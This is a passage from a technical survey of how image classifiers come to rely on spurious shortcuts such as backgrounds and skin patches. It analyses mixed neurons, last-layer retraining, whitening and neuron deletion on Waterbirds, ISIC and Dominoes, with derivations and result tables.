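| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 3.9 |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 1.2 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 2.6 |

DAR beats DFR on all six, but on CelebA the gain is smaller than the standard deviation of DFR's results over three runs. The gains also look modest compared with the change in CEP. On Dominoes, DAR removed nearly all of the digit's excess influence, but the error rate on minority pictures fell by only about a seventh, from 24.4% to 21.0%. Most of the errors DFR leaves on this dataset probably come from difficulty telling the objects apart, which is plausible for a network trained from scratch on small photographs.

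Group DRO, which trains the whole network, gives another reason for caution. With ordinary pooling, it reached 78.9% on Dominoes, about the same as DAR, and 76.7% on Waterbirds, better than DAR. Networks with ordinary pooling can therefore reach this level of accuracy. Chew and Wang report no CEP for the group DRO networks, so it isn't known whether their neurons were less mixed or their last layers were just better at cancelling the digit.

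The most informative test of pooling as a general cause uses Colored-MNIST, where colour and shape share the same pixels. There, DAR did about as well as DFR. This is consistent with DAR working by choosing positions, because no choice of positions keeps the shape and drops the colour. The shared pixels also limit how much pooling can explain. If neurons in such a network respond to both shape and colour, the network must already combine them at single positions, before any averaging. The same applies to attributes that partly overlap, such as hair colour and gender in CelebA.

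### What the pairing of the attributes does

A simple calculation shows how correlated attributes can end up in the same neuron. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let *w* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and code the label as ±1 in the same way as *b*. Suppose a neuron computes *ub* + *vw* and its output counts towards "waterbird". At the start of training, the network gives both classes equal probability for every picture, so each picture pushes *u* in proportion to the label times *b*, and *v* in proportion to the label times *w*. The bird always matches the label, so the average push on *u* is 1. The background matches in 95% of pictures, so the average push on *v* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Both weights grow at nearly the same rate, and the neuron comes to respond to both the bird and the background. If the backgrounds were random, the average push on *v* would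 be zero.

The control network on Dominoes supports this, since its maps were not mixed and it differed from the mixed network only in how digits and objects were paired. This result also rules out the simpler explanation that maps become mixed just because a filter for edges or strokes responds to digits and photographs alike, whatever the training data.

But correlation does not always lead to mixing. In the small networks that Qiu and colleagues studied, separate neurons carried the two attributes, although the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of examples. A mathematical result suggests that a different property of the data may matter more. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when a network that stores several quantities gives each its own neurons. Their network has to satisfy three requirements:

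- No neuron may have a negative value.
- Weighted sums of the neurons must reproduce every stored quantity exactly.
- Subject to that, the network keeps its squared neuron values and squared weights as small as possible.

Standard image classifiers have rough counterparts to the first and last of these. A ReLU removes negative values, and weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps weights small.

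Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for when the best such network has only pure neurons. The condition holds whenever every extreme value of one quantity occurs together with every extreme value of the other, however strongly the two are correlated. Missing combinations matter because a neuron needs a constant large enough to keep it from going negative, and that constant adds to its activity on every picture. A mixed neuron can have a smaller constant if the combination that would make it most negative never occurs.

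The ISIC skin lesion training set is an example of this, because it has no malignant lesions with patches. Let *m* be 1 for a malignant lesion and *p* be 1 for a picture with a patch, and otherwise 0. The mixed neuron 1 − *m* − *p* never goes negative, because *m* and *p* are never both 1. It is 1 for the 47% of pictures that show a benign lesion without a patch and 0 for the rest, so its average squared value is 0.47. The average squared values of two pure neurons, *m* and *p*, add up to 0.12 + 0.41 = 0.53. The condition for pure neurons therefore fails, and the best network is at least partly mixed. If malignant lesions with patches occurred, the mixed neuron would have to be 2 − *m* − *p* to avoid going negative, and its average squared value would be above 2.

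All four combinations of bird and background occur in Waterbirds, so the theorem favours separate neurons. But the theorem assumes that the network reproduces every example exactly. Dorrell and colleagues show that if the network can trade accuracy for lower activity, it ignores very rare combinations. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, and it is unclear from the theory whether that is rare enough to be ignored. In Chew and Wang's Dominoes data, each unusual pair of digit and object makes up about 0.05%. Those pairs may effectively be missing, which would make the mixing on Dominoes consistent with the theory.

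Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in small nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Removing extreme combinations of these two quantities from the data caused much more mixing than adding equally strong correlations while keeping every combination. Without the penalties and the ban on negative values, the neurons did not separate the two quantities even when they were independent. Separation seems to require something that favours it, and ordinary training of an image classifier may not favour it enough.

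This result is about networks that have to keep both quantities, so it can't be applied directly to a bird classifier, which doesn't have to reproduce the background. The prediction is still worth testing in a classifier, for instance by adding a few malignant training pictures with pasted patches and measuring whether the neurons become less mixed.

### Neurons can pick up a background that predicts nothing

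Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that mixing can arise without pooling or correlation. In their model, each input is a sum of many core patterns, whose sign follows the label, and many background patterns, which are equally common in both classes. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns by gradient descent to tell the classes apart.

The cause is that a neuron whose ReLU outputs zero for a picture learns nothing from that picture. Early in training, many neurons come to be active mostly for one class. Each picture of that class pushes the neuron to respond more strongly to everything in it, background included. Pictures of the other class would push the background weight back down, but the neuron is inactive for most of them. The average push on the background weight is proportional to

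(share of own class where active − share of other class where active) × average strength of the background pattern

If a neuron is active for 95% of one class and 5% of the other, the first factor is 0.9. In a network without ReLUs, every picture counts, so the factor is zero and the two pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under otherwise identical conditions, networks without ReLUs learn almost none of the background.

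The Dominoes control may be compatible with this result, even though its neurons barely responded to digits that predicted nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a neuron picks up a little of each of many background patterns. Replacing one ordinary background with another raises some of these contributions and lowers others, so the neuron's activation changes little. It changes a lot only if the whole background shifts in one direction, which is how they produced the failure. CEP swaps one digit for another, so it could miss a neuron that responds to digits in general. Deleting the digit would be a better check.

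The evidence is weaker for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the first step and found that neurons in trained ResNets and vision transformers favour particular classes much more than neurons in untrained ones. Their evidence for the mixing itself is mostly visual. They added red background pixels, unrelated to the class, to small photographs, and visualisations of what a trained ResNet had learned then showed clear differences in colour. These images suggest that the background had entered the neurons but don't show how much it changed their values.

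They also conjecture, with only preliminary evidence so far, that pretraining on varied data leaves background information in the network but makes it easier to separate with weighted sums. This could matter for the many networks that start from ImageNet weights.

### Learning the shortcut first

The order in which a network learns the two attributes may also affect mixing. If all neurons respond to the shortcut early in training, any core information the network learns later could end up in the same neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the first part, that all neurons respond to the shortcut early on, for a small network on artificial data.

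As in Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, each example is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a minority share ε of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. The network has one hidden layer with ReLUs.

The network learns the shortcut first because it is linear. The shortcut's average product with the label is 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 when ε is 0.1, so gradient descent increases its weight from the first steps. Neither of the first two entries predicts the label alone, so each has an average product of zero with the label. A neuron can learn the XOR rule only through the bend in its ReLU, which makes the initial updates toward the rule smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. Once the shortcut classifies the majority correctly,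 those examples produce very small updates, and learning of the XOR rule almost stops.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as *d* grows, even when the network trains for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. The proof requires ε to shrink towards zero as *d* grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed minority share such as the 5% in Waterbirds.

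For a fixed share, they give simulations and a simplified model of one neuron. In the simplified model, the core weight grows at a rate of

2ε(1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)

This is 0.28 for ε = 0.05 and 0.09 for ε = 0.01, so the core rule would take roughly three times as long to catch up with the shortcut with a 1% minority as with a 5% minority. The neuron in this model is mixed by construction, because it has to carry both attributes.

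The simulations, with ten neurons and *d* = 100, came out differently. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR rule later in training, but these were the ones with small shortcut weights, and the others kept the shortcut. The network therefore ended up with separate neurons for the two attributes, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Learning the shortcut first can explain why a network relies on it, but it did not produce mixed neurons in the one setting where LaBonte and Muthukumar could follow each neuron.

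### The learning rate

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that class selectivity rises with the learning rate. The rise can be large, with average selectivity ranging from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates for a ResNet-18 on Colored-MNIST. Accuracy on test images with random colours ranged from 68% to 92% and also tended to rise with the learning rate.

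One proposed reason is that large training steps quickly increase the scale of the network's scores, which makes its mistakes more confident. Suppose the network classifies by colour, and its score favours the colour's usual class by a margin *k*. With two classes, a picture in its class's usual colour then has a loss of log(1 + exp(−*k*)), and one in an unusual colour has a loss of log(1 + exp(*k*)). In the Colored-MNIST training set, about one picture in 40 has an unusual colour. At *k* = 1, those pictures account for about 10% of the total loss. At *k* = 5, they account for about 95%, so training mostly goes towards correcting them.

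The paper proves that this ratio of losses grows without limit as the scores grow, if the network follows the shortcut. It also reports that networks in which minority pictures reached a larger share of the loss did better on unbiased test data. A second proof, about which parts of the network receive the large updates, assumes the network has already split into core and spurious parts, so it can't explain how neurons become mixed or separate.

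The paper also compares the neurons of two ResNet-18s, trained with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001. It gives the final shares of class-dominant neurons as 55.4% and 85.9% "for the two models respectively". The previous sentence names the higher rate first, so, read literally, the network trained at the higher rate had fewer class-dominant neurons. The rest of the paper argues the opposite, which also fits the rise in average selectivity, so the two numbers may be in reverse order. This uncertainty makes them poor evidence in either direction.

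Neither reading would give the number of mixed neurons, since a class-dominant neuron can still be mixed. Large steps might make mixed neurons rarer, because confident mistakes on minority pictures push down the shortcut's weights in mixed neurons as well as pure ones. This is still a conjecture, though it would be consistent with the results.

### Too few neurons

The best known explanation for neurons with several meanings is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

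*z* = *Wx*

where *x* lists the strengths of *n* properties, *z* lists the values of a smaller number of neurons, and *W* is a table of weights. Shi and colleagues' single number that stores two yes-or-no properties is a small case of this.

Photographs vary in far more ways than a ResNet-18 has neurons at the end of its encoder, so a shortage of neurons is plausible, but it is less clear why a shortage would lead the network to combine the bird with the water in particular. Properties that often appear together, as these do, are poor candidates for sharing a neuron, but confusing them does little harm to a classifier's performance during training. Superposition could therefore contribute to this kind of mixing for much the same reason as correlation does. Cui and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders rather than image shortcuts, so their results don't test this.

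Cui and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that, even in networks with enough neurons for every property, neurons can acquire several meanings incidentally, through noise or through penalties that favour sparse activity. Training wider and narrower versions of the same network on Dominoes would help to tell the explanations apart, because if a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, wider networks should mix less. Chew and Wang ran their accuracy comparison on a ResNet-50, which has four times as many neurons as a ResNet-18, but they report CEP only for the smaller network.

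## When can new last-layer weights cancel the shortcut, and when can they not?

Let *c* stand for the bird, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *s* stand for the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. Imagine an encoder with only two neurons:

*z*₁ = *c* + *s*
*z*₂ = *c* − *s*

The neurons *z*₁ = *c* + *s* and *z*₂ = *c* − *s* are both fully mixed, because a new background changes each of them as much as a new bird does. Giving each a weight of one half cancels the background, since ½*z*₁ + ½*z*₂ = *c*, and the score then depends only on the bird. Deleting neurons can't achieve this. If only one neuron is deleted, the score is a multiple of *c* + *s* or *c* − *s* and still depends on the background. Deleting both also removes the information about the bird.

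The example also suggests why ordinary training misses these weights. Bird and background match in 95% of the training pictures. In those pictures, *z*₁ is 2 or −2 and *z*₂ is always 0, so a last layer that uses only *z*₁ classifies them all correctly. In the other 5%, *z*₁ is 0 and only *z*₂ distinguishes the birds. Half the pictures in balanced data are of this second kind, so a newly fitted last layer needs *z*₂ to classify them correctly.

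Even a neuron that responds only to the shortcut can be worth keeping, because the last layer can subtract it from a mixed one, as in *c* = (*c* + *s*) − *s*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to warn against treating weights as a measure of importance. The weights 1 and −1 are equal in size, although one of the neurons contains nothing about the bird. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls a variable a *suppressor* if it has no statistical association with the label but helps remove a disturbance from another variable. In balanced data, a pure background neuron fits this description.

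### The angle between the two directions

With more neurons, we can write the encoder's whole output as a list **z** and assume that the two attributes add up:

**z** = *c* **a**<sub>c</sub> + *s* **a**<sub>s</sub> + noise

The list **a**<sub>c</sub> gives the bird's effect on each neuron, and **a**<sub>s</sub> gives the background's. The noise is everything else that changes the neurons, such as the bird's pose. A last layer with weights **w** then computes

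score = *c* (**w** · **a**<sub>c</sub>) + *s* (**w** · **a**<sub>s</sub>) + **w** · noise

New weights **w** cancel the shortcut if **w** · **a**<sub>s</sub> = 0 and keep the bird if **w** · **a**<sub>c</sub> is not zero. Weights that do both exist unless the two directions are parallel, which would mean that every neuron mixes bird and background in the same proportion. Whether they exist therefore depends on how the directions lie relative to each other, not on how they lie relative to the neurons, which determines the mixing. In the opening example, both neurons mix bird and background, but the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so new weights can still cancel the shortcut and keep the bird.

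Cancelling the shortcut makes the score noisier when the angle θ between **a**<sub>c</sub> and **a**<sub>s</sub> is small. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the noise is independent across neurons, with variance σ² in each. The best cancelling weights point along the part of **a**<sub>c</sub> that is perpendicular to **a**<sub>s</sub>, and this part has length sin θ. To bring the bird's contribution back to full strength, the weights need length 1/sin θ, so the noise in the score has variance σ²/sin² θ.

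A fit on balanced data doesn't aim for full cancellation, though. It minimises errors, and it will leave some of the shortcut in the score if removing it would amplify the noise too much. For a least-squares fit with *c* and *s* independent, the background's influence on the score, as a share of the bird's, is

σ² cos θ / (σ² + sin² θ)

The last column below gives this share for σ² = 0.1.

| Angle between directions | Noise variance with full cancellation | Shortcut left in by the best fit |
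|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 × σ² | 0% |
| 45° | 2 × σ² | 12% |
| 30° | 4 × σ² | 25% |
| 10° | 33 × σ² | 76% |

So even the most accurate last layer available on balanced data can depend on the background. This would be consistent with Chew and Wang's result on Dominoes, where DFR raised the CEP of the predictions only from 69.9% to 81.6%.

Different backgrounds, such as oceans, lakes, bamboo and broadleaf forest, may also each have their own direction, and the last layer would have to cancel all of them. It can do so if **a**<sub>c</sub> is not a weighted sum of those directions. This condition should be easy to meet with the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50, but a few hundred balanced pictures may be too few to find the right weights. The shortcut would then remain for lack of data, even though the encoder permits cancellation.

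### Neurons that no weights can repair

All of this assumes that the attributes add up, and some mixed neurons combine them differently. In the skin lesion task, let *c* be 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, and let *s* be 1 if there is a patch and 0 if not. An encoder with the neurons max(*c*, *s*) and *s* gives these values:

| Picture | max(*c*, *s*) | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 0 | 0 |
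| Malignant, no patch | 1 | 0 |
| Benign, patch | 1 | 1 |
| Malignant, patch | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical, so any classifier built on these neurons gives both kinds of picture the same answer and gets one kind entirely wrong. Neither new weights nor a more powerful last layer can help, because the encoder has lost the information that distinguishes them.

If the two neurons are |*c* − *s*| and *s*, malignant lesions have the values (1, 0) without a patch and (0, 1) with one, while benign lesions have (0, 0) and (1, 1). These values determine the class, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two classes, although a small network with a hidden layer could. This kind of storage is probably not the main obstacle on Dominoes, because adding a layer before the last one raised the CEP after retraining only to 83.0%.

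The neuron max(*c*, *s*) resembles the one that Le and colleagues (2023) found in their ISIC network, which responded to the centre of the lesion unless a patch was present. If every neuron with information about the lesion behaved like this, last-layer retraining would fail on lesions beside patches. But one neuron that still responded to the lesion when a patch was present would be enough to recover the information, and the same network had such neurons.

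The neuron may also only appear to switch, because a heatmap shows values relative to the highest one in the picture. If the lesion produces a value of 3 and the patch produces 9, the lesion looks bright on its own and faint beside the patch, even though it contributes the same amount in both pictures. Such a neuron would be additive, and new weights could cancel the patch. Changing the lesion while leaving the patch in place would show whether the neuron switches or adds.

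### What retraining changed in each group

In the same 2023 paper, Le and colleagues applied DFR to ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds and ISIC and reported each group's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.56% | 95.56% |
| Landbird on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.53% | 95.07% |
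| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.00% | 98.61% |

On Waterbirds, the background matters less after retraining. Before DFR, accuracy on waterbirds was 23.7 percentage points lower on land than on water. Afterwards, the gap was 2.5 points. For landbirds, the gap fell from 13.1 to 4.2 points. The new weights must have cancelled most of the background's influence, shifted weight to neurons that respond mainly to the bird, or both.

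The headline result on ISIC is weaker evidence. Le and colleagues define the worst group there as malignant lesions without a patch. Its accuracy rose by 21 points, but in the same step, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points. Neither group contains any patches, so most of this looks like a general shift towards predicting "malignant". Balanced data would cause such a shift even without a shortcut, because half of the balanced pictures are malignant, compared with 12% of the training set. The average accuracy of the two groups, which is less sensitive to such a shift, rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

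The results look much better on the pictures with patches, where the network classified 95.8% of the benign ones and 98.6% of the malignant ones correctly after DFR. The neurons apparently did keep information that separates the two classes, but that information need not be about the lesion. All the malignant pictures with patches were made by editing, while the benign ones are originals, so the last layer could learn to recognise traces of editing from the 60 edited pictures in the balanced data. Some of the originals also come from a study of children's moles, so the patient's skin may help the network identify them as benign. Benign adult lesions with pasted patches would be a useful control.

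Le and colleagues got a less favourable result with a ResNet-18 in the 2025 paper. Fine-tuning its last layer on balanced ISIC data raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 57% to 75% without a patch and from 37% to 51% with one. The patch therefore lowered accuracy on these lesions by 20 points before fine-tuning and by 24 points afterwards. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%, so here too fine-tuning may have mainly shifted the decision boundary and cancelled little or none of the patch's effect.

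The encoder may still have allowed a better result. Applying DFR to a ResNet-18 trained in the same way gave a worst-group accuracy of 71%, so the procedure for finding the weights evidently made a large difference.

### Does an unchanged s-score mean that the shortcut is still in use?

The 2025 paper also compares the average s-score of all neurons with the average for those that still have a nonzero weight after DFR.

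| Network | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Weights set to zero | Average s-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ISIC | 37% → 71% | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% → 76% | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

Le and colleagues conclude that DFR works by changing how neurons combine and does not truly remove the shortcut. The table supports the first claim but not the second, because changing how neurons combine is how a last layer would cancel a shortcut.

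In the opening example, suppose both neurons have an s-score of 0.5. The classifier's output depends only on the bird if the weights are ½ and ½, and only on the background if they are ½ and −½. The average s-score of the neurons the last layer uses is 0.5 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the size or sign of the weights. We therefore can't tell from it whether the neurons' responses to the shortcut cancel.

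The averages do show that DFR didn't simply keep the neurons with low s-scores. On ISIC, it kept about 102 of the ResNet-18's 512 neurons. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, choosing that many at random would typically shift the average by about 0.01, which matches the observed shift. On Waterbirds, the drop of 0.03 is probably larger than chance would produce, so DFR may have been slightly more likely to keep neurons that respond to the bird. For ViT-B/16 on ISIC, the average rose while worst-group accuracy improved by 60 points.

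The heatmaps in the 2023 paper are better evidence because they include the new weights. Le and colleagues used class activation maps, which multiply each feature map by its last-layer weight and add the results at each position. In a ResNet, the score is the average of this map over all positions, plus a constant. If two neurons respond to the patch at the same position and their contributions cancel, the map stays dark there. Le and colleagues show maps for three benign images with patches. In one, DFR moved the highlighted area from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion became brighter but part of the patch stayed highlighted.

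This suggests that cancellation was incomplete in those two pictures, but doesn't prove it. A negative contribution elsewhere in the picture can also cancel a positive one on the patch, and then the patch would be bright without affecting the score.

According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), many popular explanation methods give importance to suppressors, and for a linear model several of them return the weights. Applied to the neurons *c* + *s* and *s*, such a method would mark the background neuron as important even though the score ignores the background. This is less of a problem for a gradient heatmap over pixels, because if the background cancels exactly, a small change to a background pixel leaves the score unchanged and the gradient at that pixel is zero. The simplest way to check whether the score depends on the background is to add or remove the patch and measure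 how much the score changes.

### Where the zero weights come from

Le and colleagues took the many zero weights as a sign that DFR identifies irrelevant neurons and removes their influence. But the small number of balanced pictures could account for most of the zeros in the ResNet-50, on both ISIC and Waterbirds. Their Waterbirds validation set has 372 waterbirds, half on each background, so a balanced selection contains 744 pictures. With at most one nonzero weight per picture, at least 64% of the 2,048 weights would be zero, and they report 65%. The guaranteed share of zeros would be lower if they averaged the weights from several selections, as the original method does, but the 65% is still not evidence that two thirds of the neurons were spurious.

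The ResNet-18 has only 512 neurons, so the same limit would not force any weights to zero on Waterbirds. The number of zeros there depends on the strength of the penalty and on how many neurons carry similar information, since the fit can drop near-duplicates regardless of what they respond to.

Last layers can be sparse for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) fits last layers with an elastic net, a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, so that people have only a few neurons to inspect for each class. It does this for ordinary image classification and text sentiment, and the user chooses how sparse the layer should be. Le and colleagues mention that researchers have pruned 60–70% of the weights in whole networks with little effect on accuracy. A fair control would apply DFR's penalty to the same number of pictures with the *usual*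 pairing of bird and background. If about as many weights became zero, the zeros would not be evidence about the shortcut.

The ℓ1 penalty may hinder cancellation, because it favors using few neurons and cancellation needs several mixed neurons at once. An ℓ2 penalty doesn't have this bias, because the sum of squared weights stays the same when the axes rotate, but it has a different one.

### Why a linear fit prefers strong signals

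In the Waterbirds example, with the two classes equally common, *c* + *s* has a variance of 3.8 in the training data and *c* − *s* has a variance of 0.2. A neuron with variance *V* needs a weight of 1/√*V* to make a contribution of typical size 1 to the score, and that weight adds 1/*V* to an ℓ2 penalty. The added penalty is about 0.26 for *c* + *s*, which combines bird and background, and 5 for *c* − *s*, which the last layer needs to cancel the background, so it is 19 times as large for *c* − *s*.

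Holstege and colleagues derived the general rule. They describe the neuron values by their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. If *V*<sub>j</sub> is the variance along direction *j*, and *u*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the score depends on that direction in units of its standard deviation, the ℓ2 penalty is

τ (*u*₁²/*V*₁ + *u*₂²/*V*₂ + …)

where τ sets its strength. Dependence on a high-variance direction is cheap. If the shortcut lies along such a direction, the fit will tend to rely on it even when other directions predict the label equally well.

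They prove that the maximum-margin classifier has the same preference. But Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers stay far from that classifier, so the argument based on the penalty is more relevant.

The remedy is *whitening*, which transforms the neuron values before the fit:

1. Subtract each neuron's average.
2. Rotate the axes so that they follow the principal directions.
3. Divide the values along each direction by their standard deviation.

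After whitening, all directions have a variance of 1 and are penalised equally. This changes which weights have the smallest penalty, but it adds no information, because a weighted sum of whitened values is also a weighted sum of the original neurons.

Standardising, which rescales each neuron separately, is not enough in general. If the neurons are *c* and *s*, both already have variance 1, so standardising changes nothing and *c* − *s* remains a low-variance direction. If they are *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, which are uncorrelated, standardising has the same effect as whitening. The result of standardising depends on how the neurons mix the attributes, while a whitened fit gives the same classifier in both cases.

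### What whitening gained

Holstege and colleagues first fitted last layers to ordinary, biased training data, balancing only the classes. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, whitening the neuron values raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over raw values and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. Standardising alone, which DFR does before its fit, thus lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, the text benchmark.

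To check the explanation, Holstege and colleagues measured the variance of the neuron values along the direction of each classifier's weights. The weights pointed along high-variance directions without whitening and along much lower-variance directions with it. This was also true on MultiNLI, where accuracy didn't improve. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance signal in that dataset, and that a classifier may need those words to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

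Holstege and colleagues think that whitening added little to DFR outside Waterbirds because DFR already relied less on high-variance directions in the other datasets. The small example is consistent with this explanation, because *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* both have a variance of 2 in balanced data. Balancing removes the bias that comes from the pairing of the attributes, but not the bias that comes from shortcuts producing larger neuron values than the object does.

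In their mathematical model, whitening removes the advantage of a strong signal, but a classifier fitted to biased data still uses the shortcut if the core attribute is hard to measure, because the shortcut usually agrees with the label. One input measures the core attribute and another measures the shortcut, each with noise of variance σ², and the remaining inputs are pure noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. If there are more noise inputs than examples, their formulas for the whitened classifier give the shortcut about 2% as much influence as the core attribute when σ² is 0.01, and 59% as much when σ² is 1. Making the shortcut's signal larger changes neither figure.

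Whitening can also backfire. If there are about as many neurons as pictures, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into large, meaningless signals. Holstege and colleagues limit this by correcting the estimated variances. A more basic limitation is that whitening relies on shortcuts lying along high-variance directions. Where the object produces the stronger signal, whitening would make the shortcut relatively easier for the last layer to use.

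### When the core attribute is the less reliable clue

The remaining possibility is that training itself pushes the two directions towards each other. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) identifies conditions under which this happens. It defines *core noise* as the rate at which the label disagrees with the core attribute, and *spurious noise* as the rate at which the label disagrees with the shortcut. For the usual version of Waterbirds, it puts core noise at 0% and spurious noise at 5%, which makes the bird the more reliable clue. Hill and colleagues point out that some of the dataset's labels are wrong, so its actual core noise is somewhat above zero.

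Their theory covers a network with two linear layers that predicts a number. Write *C* for the variance of the core noise and *S* for that of the spurious noise. The best predictor on the training data gives the core attribute a share of

*S* / (*C* + *S*)

and gives the rest to the shortcut. If *C* is 1 and *S* is 4, the core attribute gets 80%. With the numbers reversed, it gets 20%. An encoder with one neuron would then compute 0.2 × core + 0.8 × shortcut. To restore the core attribute to full strength, retraining has to multiply the neuron by 5, which gives the shortcut a weight of 4. This is the case of parallel directions, where no weights can separate the attributes.

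For networks with more neurons, Ye and colleagues proved that when *C* is smaller than *S*, the error after retraining is at most 1 + *C*/*S* times the lowest possible error, once training has run long enough. With *C* = 1 and *S* = 4, the error is at most 25% above the lowest possible. When *C* is larger than *S*, they proved a lower bound on the error that can grow in proportion to *C*/*S*.

They tested this by flipping labels. On Dominoes, they compared an encoder trained on the task with the ImageNet encoder it started from, and fitted a new last layer to each. When core noise was lower than spurious noise, the trained encoder was up to 6.7 points better. As core noise grew relative to spurious noise, the trained encoder became up to 12 points worse, because training on the task had made the core attribute harder to recover.

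On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues kept spurious noise at 5% and raised core noise from 0% to 10%. The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. They formed groups by background alone, so these numbers aren't comparable with those of other papers.

| Core noise | Encoder trained on Waterbirds | Only ImageNet features | A quarter of the features kept from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
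| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

The flipped labels must have damaged the encoder. They were also in the data used for retraining, but the ImageNet features went through the same retraining and lost almost nothing. The trained encoder fell behind the ImageNet one at 6% core noise, just above the 5% at which the background becomes the more reliable clue. On CelebA the decline was smaller, from 95.0% to 92.4%, and the trained encoder remained slightly better than the ImageNet one.

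The last column shows results for Ye and colleagues' own method, which freezes some features from the ImageNet encoder and trains the rest. It prevented most of the loss on Waterbirds, presumably because the frozen features still represented the bird in a direction that training had not shifted towards the background.

Standard benchmarks may make last-layer retraining look more dependable than it is, because the object in them is usually a more reliable clue than the shortcut. Skin lesions could be a harder case, because every training picture with a patch shows a benign lesion, while a lesion's appearance doesn't always show whether it is malignant. For the pictures with patches, the patch is therefore the more reliable clue, and training on them does little to make an encoder represent the lesion separately.

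## What happens when neurons judged spurious are switched off?

Deleting a mixed neuron removes its core information along with the shortcut, while keeping it leaves both in the score. If an encoder had only the neurons *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, no deletion could isolate the bird. But a real encoder has hundreds of neurons, and several may carry similar information about the bird, in which case deleting one loses little of that information. The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how much core information survives the deletion, which only experiments can determine.

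### Deleting the neurons with the highest s-scores

Le and colleagues (2025) switched off neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC by zeroing the last-layer weights of every neuron with an s-score above 0.7, meaning that its heatmap lay mostly on the coloured patch. They did this once with the original last layer and once before fine-tuning the last layer on group-balanced data.

| Last layer | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch pasted in |
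|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Original, neurons deleted | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, neurons deleted | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

With the original last layer, deleting the neurons raised accuracy on the worst group by three points, or about 25 of its 821 pictures. The patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 19 points, compared with 20 before the deletion. On pictures without patches, accuracy fell by two points on benign lesions and rose by two on malignant ones, which looks like a slight shift towards predicting "malignant".

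The small effect isn't surprising. The s-scores in this network only go up to 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.7 deletes only the highest-scoring neurons and leaves all the mid-range ones, many of which also respond to the patch. Le and colleagues don't report how many neurons they deleted. They conclude that they can find some critical neurons but not a complete set, because they don't know how the neurons interact. Lowering the cut-off in steps, and comparing each step with deleting the same number of random neurons, would show when the loss of lesion information starts to outweigh the benefit of the deletions.

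The five-point gain after fine-tuning needs a different explanation. Deleting neurons can't make a better last layer possible, since fine-tuning could have set the same weights to zero. The gain therefore means that fine-tuning alone did not find the best weights for this group, as DFR's better result had already suggested.

### Would deleting mixed neurons be catastrophic?

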